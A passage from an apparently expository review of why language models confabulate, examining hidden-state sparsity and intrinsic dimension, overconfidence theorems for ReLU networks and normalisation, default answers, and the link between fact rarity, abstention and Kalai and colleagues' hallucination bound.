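Here $N$ is the number of reference states, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. Because $r_k$ is raised to the power $d$, the estimate is extremely sensitive to it when $d$ is large. If $r_k$ grows by 1%, the estimated density falls by a factor of about 1.2 in 20 dimensions and about $5\times10^{17}$ in 4,096 dimensions.

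The appropriate value of $d$ is the number of directions in which the hidden states near $h$ actually vary, their *local intrinsic dimension*. For points along a wire that winds through a room, it is 1, although the room has three dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use a definition based on how quickly a ball around $h$ fills up as it grows:

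$$d(h)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log P(B(h,r))}{\log r}$$

where $P(B(h,r))$ is the probability that a hidden state falls within distance $r$ of $h$. In practice, researchers estimate it from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d(h)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k(h)}{r_i(h)}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k=3$ and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 0.96, so the states seem to lie along a line. With neighbours at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, it is about 7.4. The second estimate is higher because, in many dimensions, a ball's volume grows so quickly with its radius that the nearest neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance.

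*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) estimates the dimension using only each state's two nearest neighbours. It divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first. It then sorts these ratios and plots $-\log(1-F)$ against the logarithm of the ratio, where $F$ is the share of states whose ratio is no larger. The points should fall on a straight line through the origin, and the slope is the estimated dimension.

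All these estimates depend only on ratios of distances. If every hidden state were ten times further from its neighbours, the estimated dimension would be the same. Intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't measure sparsity, though we need it to convert distances into densities.

### Almost all of the space is empty

If we divide each axis into ten bins, a flat page has 100 cells and a space with 4,096 dimensions has $10^{4096}$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token prompts. Even if the model put each prompt in a separate cell, it would fill only one cell in $10^{4046}$. A new question will almost certainly land in a cell that no training text reached, whether or not the model can answer it.

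A more forgiving test is whether a new point lies inside the *convex hull* of earlier ones. On a flat page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as a new point falling inside the hull and extrapolation as one falling outside. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ earlier points. That is roughly $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions and $10^{613}$ for 4,096.

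Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier whose internal vectors have 512 dimensions. When they used ten of those dimensions, 90% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 dimensions, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Neural networks often classify new images well anyway, so the researchers conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will fail. This is a problem for the Hugging Face forum post that blamed confabulation on extrapolation, because by the hull definition a model extrapolates on practically every question, including the ones it gets right.

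In high dimensions, most points also lie far from where the density is highest. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. Its density is highest at the centre, but in 4,096 dimensions nearly all points are about 64 units from the centre. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical point is therefore about 4,096. A hidden state with a distance of 0 would get the best possible score despite being unlike any of the others.

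The best reply to these problems is to compare a hidden state only with the states that real text produces. If real states lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, they can be close together along that surface even though the space around it is empty. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 dimensions. He compressed that layer with an autoencoder and found that eight dimensions, or even four, were enough to keep the same accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of new images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

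This doesn't contradict Balestriero and colleagues, who showed that the hull test fails even for data on a one-dimensional curve, if the curve bends through many other dimensions. If training points lie along an arc, a new point on the arc between two of them is outside the hull, because the straight line between its neighbours passes inside the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot in effect straightened the arc before applying the test. He also found that a new image's distance from the training images was a better guide than the hull to whether the network would classify it correctly.

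Several studies report that language models' hidden states also have a low intrinsic dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that it peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises. The estimates also tend to increase through the early layers, as they did in three language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can't increase from layer to layer if each layer stretches small distances by no more than some fixed factor, which they argue is true of almost all common architectures.

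Taken literally, the definition even gives a dimension of zero for a language model. A finite number of prompts produces a finite number of separate points, so a small enough ball around one hidden state contains no others. An estimate of 20 must therefore describe how a particular sample of states is spaced at a particular scale. Hidden states from real text may well lie near lower-dimensional surfaces, but these estimates aren't a reliable measure of how many dimensions the surfaces have. We can still compare two questions without knowing that number. If the dimension is similar around both, the question with the larger $r_k$ is in the sparser region.

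### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. Now let's describe the same points by $y=x^2$. This loses no information, because we can always recover $x$ from $y$. But squaring pushes the small values together and spreads the large ones apart. The rule for converting the density is

$$p_Y(y)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|}=\frac{1}{2x}$$

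which gives 5 for the point that was at 0.1 and about 0.56 for the point that was at 0.9. One is now in a region nine times as dense as the other, though nothing has changed except the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any distribution with positive density everywhere, and nearly any ranking of its points, some reversible change of coordinates makes the densities follow that ranking. So we can't identify unusual points from even a perfect density estimate unless we have a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

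Sparsity is hard to measure in a language model because the result can depend on the layer. Each layer transforms the hidden states in a complicated way, so a question could be in a dense region at layer 10 and a sparse one at layer 20, even if the model keeps all its information about the prompt. Rotating the residual stream preserves every distance. Stretching one axis changes the distances between neighbours but not Mahalanobis distances, because the covariance matrix stretches along with the points. A transformation that bends the space can change both kinds of distance.

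The BERT result shows how much the choice of distance can matter. Rare words were further from their neighbours, but their vectors were also longer, with an average length of 1.45 compared with 0.95 for the most common words. Dividing Li and colleagues' neighbour distances by these lengths gives about 0.81 for the most common words and 0.90 for the rarest group, which shrinks the gap from 69% to about 11%. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that much of the apparent sparsity around rare words comes from the length of their vectors.

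Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the layer and the distance measure before checking which answers are wrong. Someone who instead tries 32 layers and several distance measures has a good chance of finding a combination in which the wrong answers look isolated. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that the most informative layer varies with the task, so there is no obvious default, but a researcher can choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another.

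Another solution is to use the ratio of two densities, one for the states of interest and one for a background set. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* takes a similar approach. It is a hidden state's squared distance to the main reference set minus its squared distance to a background set, such as a large collection of web pages. The result depends on which background set the researcher picks, but that choice is visible, so other people can dispute it.

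### The full training text is out of reach

Ideally, the reference set would contain the hidden states from all of the training text. A state with 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a trillion tokens would need about 8 petabytes for a single layer. The weights changed throughout training, so researchers would also have to run the finished model over the whole corpus again. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often keep the corpus secret, and that a small sample of such varied text is likely to be biased.

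Studies therefore use much smaller reference sets. Schulte and Rügamer's estimates for language models come from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 maths questions with at most 30 generated tokens each, which gives no more than 1,500 states per layer. Compared with those states, a question about French cooking would probably look isolated, even if the training text contained thousands of recipes.

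The choice of reference states can also make the argument circular. Vazhentsev and colleagues take theirs from answers that met a standard of correctness. That is sensible for a tool that flags errors, but a large distance then means that a state is unlike those from the model's good answers, rather than that it was rarely reached in training. We couldn't use this distance to show that sparsity causes errors, because it already depends on which answers were correct.

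One of Liu and colleagues' scores normally requires the average of the training states. They replace that average with a point calculated from the readout's weights, which removes the need for reference data and slightly improves the detection of wrong answers, raising the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66. For the model in that test, the calculated point is the origin, so the score no longer measures how much training text reached a region.

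Researchers can still test a density measure without the full corpus. A useful measure should rank questions in roughly the same order when we swap one reasonable reference set for another, and it should predict something that wasn't used to build it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, for example, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states within each prompt and found that it correlated strongly with how improbable the prompt's tokens were, on average, under the model. Shuffling the tokens raised the intrinsic dimension. The estimate may be a poor guide to the true dimension, as Schulte and Rügamer argue, but it does reflect something about how the model processes the text.

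Odd phrasing or an unusual format can also move a hidden state away from the others, so the sparse-region explanation needs a stricter test. A density measure would have to predict which answers are false among questions with similar wording and length, and the researchers would have to choose the reference set without knowing which answers were correct.

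## Why would a model answer confidently far from its training data?

Even if a question leads a model into a region that its training text barely covered, the sparse-region explanation is incomplete until we know why the model answers instead of abstaining, and why it answers confidently. Researchers have proposed several reasons, mostly based on theory and experiments on image classifiers. They disagree about whether a model should become more or less confident further from its training data. Most of their arguments apply to only one of the three senses of confidence (tone, token probability and agreement between samples).

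### Every hidden state has a winning token

Some token always gets the highest score from the readout, so Liu and colleagues treat the readout as a classifier with one class per token. The *decision region* of a token $c$ is the set of final hidden states $z$ for which $c$ has the highest score:

$$\mathcal{R}_c=\{z : w_c\cdot z+b_c\ \ge\ w_v\cdot z+b_v\ \text{ for every token } v\}$$

Here $w_v$ is the readout vector of token $v$, and $b_v$ is a constant added to the token's score. In some models, such as Llama 3.2, $b_v$ is zero. Together, the regions cover the whole space.

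In the toy example, the readout vectors were (1, 1) for "dog", (2, 0) for "cat" and (2, −1) for "chair". "Cat" scores highest wherever the second coordinate is positive but smaller than the first. "Dog" scores highest above that wedge and "chair" below it. All three regions extend outward from the origin without limit. The hidden state (1000, 1) may be unlike any that training text produced, but its scores are 1,001 for "dog", 2,000 for "cat" and 1,999 for "chair", so "cat" scores highest there, just as it does at (3, 1).

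The readout has no region reserved for uncertainty. An abstention such as "I don't know" consists of ordinary tokens, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token can begin one only if "I" scores higher than every other first word. Training has to make this happen for questions the model can't answer. Training can also encourage the model to answer those questions anyway, for example through fine-tuning on facts it never learned or tests that reward lucky guesses.

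A model always produces some output, but it doesn't have to be confident in it. Near a boundary between regions where different tokens score highest, the top two tokens have almost the same score, which is why Liu and colleagues use the distance to these boundaries to detect errors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the highest-scoring token could have a probability only slightly above 0.00001, so something else must explain high token probability and agreement between samples.

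### Confidence that grows with distance

One candidate comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a simple unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Many image classifiers consist of layers of these units. Hein and colleagues prove that such a classifier becomes almost certain of its answer if we move far enough in nearly any direction. The proof has four steps:

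1. For a given input, each unit is either on (its input is positive) or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network only multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds constants. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions.
2. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
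3. In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha(V_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $V_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants $a_k$ stop mattering, and the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

We can see the last step with two tokens. If their scores differ by $g$, softmax gives the leading token a probability of

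$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

When a model chooses between two tokens, a gap of 1 between their logits gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 0.73. If the readout adds no constants, multiplying the hidden state by ten increases the gap to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The state still points in the same direction, so the scaling adds no evidence for the answer.

The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same $V_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also implies that dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because the probability still gets close to 1 further out. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the answers far from the training data have high confidence.

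Some other designs avoid high confidence in the original classes far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to each training example, gives all classes nearly equal probability there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a ReLU classifier can answer "don't know" far from the data if its designers add a suitable extra class for that answer, which provably dominates the original classes there.

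The theorem is less relevant to sparse regions than the paper's title suggests. "Far away" means far from the origin, so an empty gap between two clusters of training examples doesn't count. The theorem also requires unbounded inputs. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A language model's inputs are bounded too, because each token in a prompt has a fixed embedding.

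The argument for this result fails for most language models because they have a further step. If the result did apply to them, it would explain both high token probability and agreement between repeated samples, because a program that draws a token with probability 0.99995 almost always draws the same one.

### What normalisation changes

In Llama models, the normalisation step before the readout divides the final hidden state by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates (leaving out some learned multipliers):

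$$\text{norm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

For the toy state (1, 2), the root mean square is about 1.58, so the normalised state is (0.63, 1.26). For (10, 20), the root mean square is about 15.8, and the normalised state is again (0.63, 1.26), so scaling the hidden state by ten no longer changes the scores. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, a slightly different version that first subtracts the average of the coordinates, but the scale cancels out in the same way.

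A normalised vector always has length $\sqrt d$, which limits how far apart two scores can be. In the toy model, the gap between "dog" and "cat" can't exceed 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 if they are the only two tokens. With 4,096 dimensions, the length is 64, and the limit can easily be high enough for a transformer to be nearly certain about an unfamiliar question. That confidence has to come from the direction of the hidden state, and training determines which directions lead to high confidence.

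Normalisation earlier in a network also affects its output far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that, without normalisation, some training sets make a network's average output grow without limit as inputs move further from the data. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output within a fixed bound. In the paper's experiments on simple curves, a plain ReLU network continued the local trend in a straight line, while the networks with normalisation soon levelled off.

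This theorem covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, and the average is over random starting weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with normalisation can fit their training data as well as possible and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The bound therefore depends on both the network's design and how training chooses the weights. It limits only the size of the outputs, which can still be wrong.

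In a transformer, a longer hidden state can even mean lower confidence. Let's give the toy state a third coordinate that the readout ignores. For (1, 2, 0), the normalised gap between "dog" and "cat" is 0.77, and if those are the only two tokens, the probability of "dog" is 0.68. For (1, 2, 10), the large third coordinate makes normalisation shrink the other two, so the gap falls to 0.17 and the probability to 0.54.

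*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that language models use this mechanism. The last layer of GPT-2 contains *entropy neurons*, which add large vectors in directions that have almost no direct effect on the readout. Normalisation then shrinks the other components, which spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens but rarely changes which token is most likely. The paper found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

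Researchers tested one of these neurons by giving GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model becomes very confident the second time, because it can copy. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which means the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. GPT-2 models without normalisation still had the same neurons, but switching them off made almost no difference.

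Entropy neurons can change token probabilities without changing the wording of an answer. The experiments show that training can make a transformer less confident, so its design doesn't make overconfidence unavoidable. It's unclear from the experiments whether these neurons respond to questions about unfamiliar subjects.

### Falling back on a default

Other experiments found that networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on inputs that differed from their training data, such as blurred photographs or sketches of familiar objects. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant. That constant was roughly the *optimal constant solution*, the best single output for a network that can't see its input:

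$$f^*=\arg\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the correct training answers and $\mathcal L$ is the penalty for an error. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, the constant is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

Kang and colleagues attribute this to shrinking internal vectors. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors that line up less well with the weights than familiar ones do, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the constants dominate. Suppose the last layer adds ln 0.7 to the score for "cat" and ln 0.3 to the score for "dog". If the rest of each score has shrunk to zero, softmax gives probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3.

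This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, because Hein and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used inputs of ordinary size whose internal vectors became smaller.

The evidence comes from eight datasets and three training objectives, but only one dataset was text. On that dataset, DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified Amazon reviews and did not generate text. The drift also appeared in small image networks with layer normalisation. But in a language model, the final normalisation restores a shrunken hidden state to full length, and the readout in Llama 3.2 has no constants that could supply a default output. A language model might still revert to a default, but the mechanism would have to be at least partly different.

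In one exception among the image experiments, Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, and a network that estimates age moved away from its default and predicted older ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can contain a familiar cue that leads to a specific wrong answer instead of a generic one. An invented name that sounds Irish might have a similar effect on a language model.

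Whether the default is cautious depends on the training objective. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$. Abstaining earns 0, so it is the best default, and the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier learned only to name the correct class, so its default was to name a class, and it almost never abstained.

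### What a default answer would look like

When asked about someone's birthplace, a language model might default to places according to how often each appears as a birthplace in its training text. This is more plausible than defaulting to the overall frequency of each token, which would favour words like "the". However, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less certain predictions of Pythia 410M were closer to these overall frequencies.

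*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model learning this kind of default. The model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, was trained on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. It first learned how common each attribute value was across the whole population. Its performance then plateaued at the best score possible without knowing anything about particular people. It began to link names to facts only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people.

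Suppose a model with such a default is asked where an Irish politician was born, and its training text has no information about him. If 40% of the Irish politicians in that text were born in Dublin, the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.4, and the program may draw it. Suppose it does. The answer, "He was born in Dublin", is based only on what is common among Irish politicians, but readers will take it as a specific claim about him because it is worded like a sentence about a politician the training text does cover.

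The default explains the confident tone in this case, but not high token probability. It doesn't produce much agreement either. If each sample has a 40% chance of naming Dublin, five samples will all name it only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$). Agreement is much more likely when one value dominates. If 95% of Irish politicians in the training text spoke English, five samples would all name English about 77% of the time. A default can therefore produce a confident tone, high token probability and agreement together, but mainly for answers that are true of most people in the group, so those guesses are usually right.

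Zucchet and colleagues also found that once their model had learned facts about particular people, it became overconfident about people it had never encountered. If it had defaulted to the population frequencies, its probabilities would have stayed close to them. This result makes it harder to blame confabulation on that default. The model was small and trained on artificial text, but its behavior suggests that learning to recall specific facts can replace a cautious default with specific guesses.

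### A theory of inference as movement

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory resembling the sparse-region explanation. It describes inference as movement towards the prompt from regions that the training data support well. Common but misleading associations can divert the model onto a shortcut, which may lead through weakly supported regions where its behaviour becomes unstable.

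One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Many models recommend walking, presumably because training text usually associates short distances with walking.

In the formal model, a prompt $z$ contains *keys*, which are cues such as "car wash" and "50 metres". Each key suggests a *task*, such as checking what the errand requires or choosing transport by distance. The probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted average over pairs of key $k$ and task $t$:

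$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

Hu and colleagues then make several simplifying assumptions:

- Only the correct key and task and their shortcut rivals carry any real weight.
- The rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of these rivals, so their frequencies in the training text decide between them.
- Each route leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and the shortcut gives its answer at least as high a probability as the correct route gives the right one.

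Under these assumptions, the main theorem is that the ratio of the shortcut answer's probability to the right answer's is at least roughly the ratio of their frequencies in training. If the shortcut pair was three times as common, the model might give the shortcut answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.2. A second theorem puts a lower limit on the resulting error, measured by the total variation distance (from 0 to 1) between the model's predictions and an ideal model's. Suppose the ideal model would give the right answer a probability 0.85 higher than the shortcut answer's. The actual model gives the right answer a probability 0.4 lower, so the distance is at least $(0.4+0.85)/2=0.625$.

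The result depends mostly on the second assumption, because if nothing in the prompt can change the odds, we should expect the more common pair to win. Hu and colleagues say the assumption suits cues that rarely appeared together in training, where the model hasn't learned how one affects the other. They also give a weaker version in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each route by up to a factor of $B$. The shortcuts are then sure to dominate only if they are more than $B^2$ times as common, or more than nine times if $B$ is 3.

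The theory assumes the movement through latent space. Neither theorem contains a position, a distance or a density, and the proofs would be the same without the description of regions. Hu and colleagues didn't track hidden states through such regions either. They describe their evidence as behavioural and note that they couldn't observe the relevant training frequencies.

Their main experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both people, then a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. On 500 other questions, about everyday choices like the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

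The researchers also asked the models about the decisive fact for each scientist in separate questions. With its low thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong person. This suggests that the model often had the facts and failed to use them. The figure probably overstates how often, because each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. If the model did have the facts, its error wasn't a confabulation in the causal sense. Hu and colleagues say that their experiments don't cover open-ended fabrication due to missing knowledge.

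The evidence that frequency causes the errors is also weak. All eight model settings made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas models that simply favoured famous names would be expected to make more. GPT-5.2 with its high thinking setting was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are associations between a person and a particular award, institution or role. This is possible, but they didn't count how often those associations occur in training text.

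The theorem compares the token probabilities of two answers, and it only requires the wrong answer to be more likely than the right one, even by a small margin. The experiments instead measured the confidence that models stated in their text. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat's stated confidence averaged about 85 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's, on its low setting, averaged 97 when it was right and 76 when it was wrong. These numbers are part of the text that the model writes, so they are closer to tone than to token probability.

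The best evidence on agreement comes from a test of semantic entropy on the scientist questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was only 0.528, so the model's answers varied almost as much when it was right as when it was wrong. This may be partly because the questions offered only two names, so even random guesses would often agree.

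## Do models fabricate more about things that were rare in training?

When researchers ask models about subjects that are more or less common in the training text, the models get rare facts wrong more often. But when a model lacks a fact, whether it invents one or declines to answer depends heavily on the model.

### Accuracy and frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention the entities in both a question and its answer. For a question about where George Orwell was born, those would be documents that mention both Orwell and Motihari. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. This held for several sets of questions, several training corpora and models with up to 176 billion parameters. The paper reports that the relationship is causal as well as correlational.

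Larger models were better at rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Giving a model retrieved documents made its accuracy depend less on its training data.

When a company keeps its training text secret, outsiders can't count the documents that mention a fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) instead uses the popularity of the entity in the question as a rough guide to how often people discuss it on the web. Its dataset, PopQA, consists of questions made from facts in the database Wikidata. Popularity is easier to obtain than a document count, but it describes the entity rather than the particular fact, so a famous singer would score high even on a question about their secondary school, which very few documents may mention.

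Both papers are about accuracy, and a model can score badly on rare facts either by confabulating, which means inventing answers, or by declining to answer.

### Inventing an answer or declining to give one

*KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about entities from a knowledge graph, a database of things and their relations, and classifies each response as matching the entity's description, hallucinated or abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description 38.8% of the time, so they seem to know about equally much, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%. The remaining responses, about 31% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, were presumably abstentions. Abstaining often also makes a model less useful. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer almost half of the questions.

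*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on invented terms and entities, which also holds rarity fixed. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases, Mistral in 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the difference between models is probably general caution.

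The newest models differ just as much. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The benchmark reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The benchmark doesn't sort its questions by rarity.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so it probably knew fewer of the answers than Fable 5.1 but gave far fewer wrong ones.

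How rare a fact is in the training text is therefore a good predictor of whether a model has learned it, but a much poorer predictor of what the model does when it hasn't.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

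*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes factual errors likely even if the text contains no falsehoods. For facts with no pattern, the paper proves that the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know".

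It isn't obvious why the number of birthdays that appear once should matter. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The argument then has three steps:

1. Pick one of the 100 million statements at random and check whether any of the others gives the same person's birthday. In 20% of cases, none does. A new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the one we picked, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns a person whose birthday is missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
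2. Training can't help with the missing birthdays. If they follow no pattern, we could choose them at random after training had finished, and the model would be exactly the same. Any attempt to sort true dates from false ones for these people, using the model's probabilities, will therefore do no better than a coin toss. On a test made up equally of true statements and random false ones, it gets half of these cases wrong, which is 10% of the whole test.
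3. A general theorem links sorting to writing. It treats a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and shows that the model produces false statements at least about twice as often as this rule missorts them. Twice 10% is 20%.

The third step relies on *calibration*, which here means that the model's output falls below the threshold about as often as real text does. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so a low-probability date from the model is nearly always wrong.

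The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears once with an answer, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. In our example, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, the third term rises to about 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls to under 8%.

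The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, also constructs a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else, so its error rate is about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. All its errors are about people whose birthday never appeared. The theorem uses the birthdays seen once only to estimate how many such people there are, so it doesn't show that a model will forget a fact it has seen once.

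### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the options and is independent of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text is free of errors, and that questions to the model have the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last three assumptions fail.

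The assumption of no pattern is more restrictive. It suits birthdays better than birthplaces, since a person's name is often a clue to where they were born. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* was published, from systematic facts, which follow from rules, and notes that the theory applies only to arbitrary facts. Errors about systematic facts can have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 erred because it was a poor model for the task, since the two models probably had similar training data.

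The most important condition is calibration. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because the training text often gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that if the miscalibration $\delta$ isn't zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining should leave a flexible enough model with a small $\delta$. Later training can increase $\delta$ again. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, and a finished chatbot can have an error rate below it by abstaining.

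### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared once in training and measured how often models produced false statements. Their simplest models were bigram models, which only record how often one item follows another. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. When such a model generates a new record, it chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can easily give one drama the year of another.

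As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. For calibrated models, the bound would require almost 100% of generated records to be false when every training record appeared only once. These models were miscalibrated, and became more so as more facts appeared only once.

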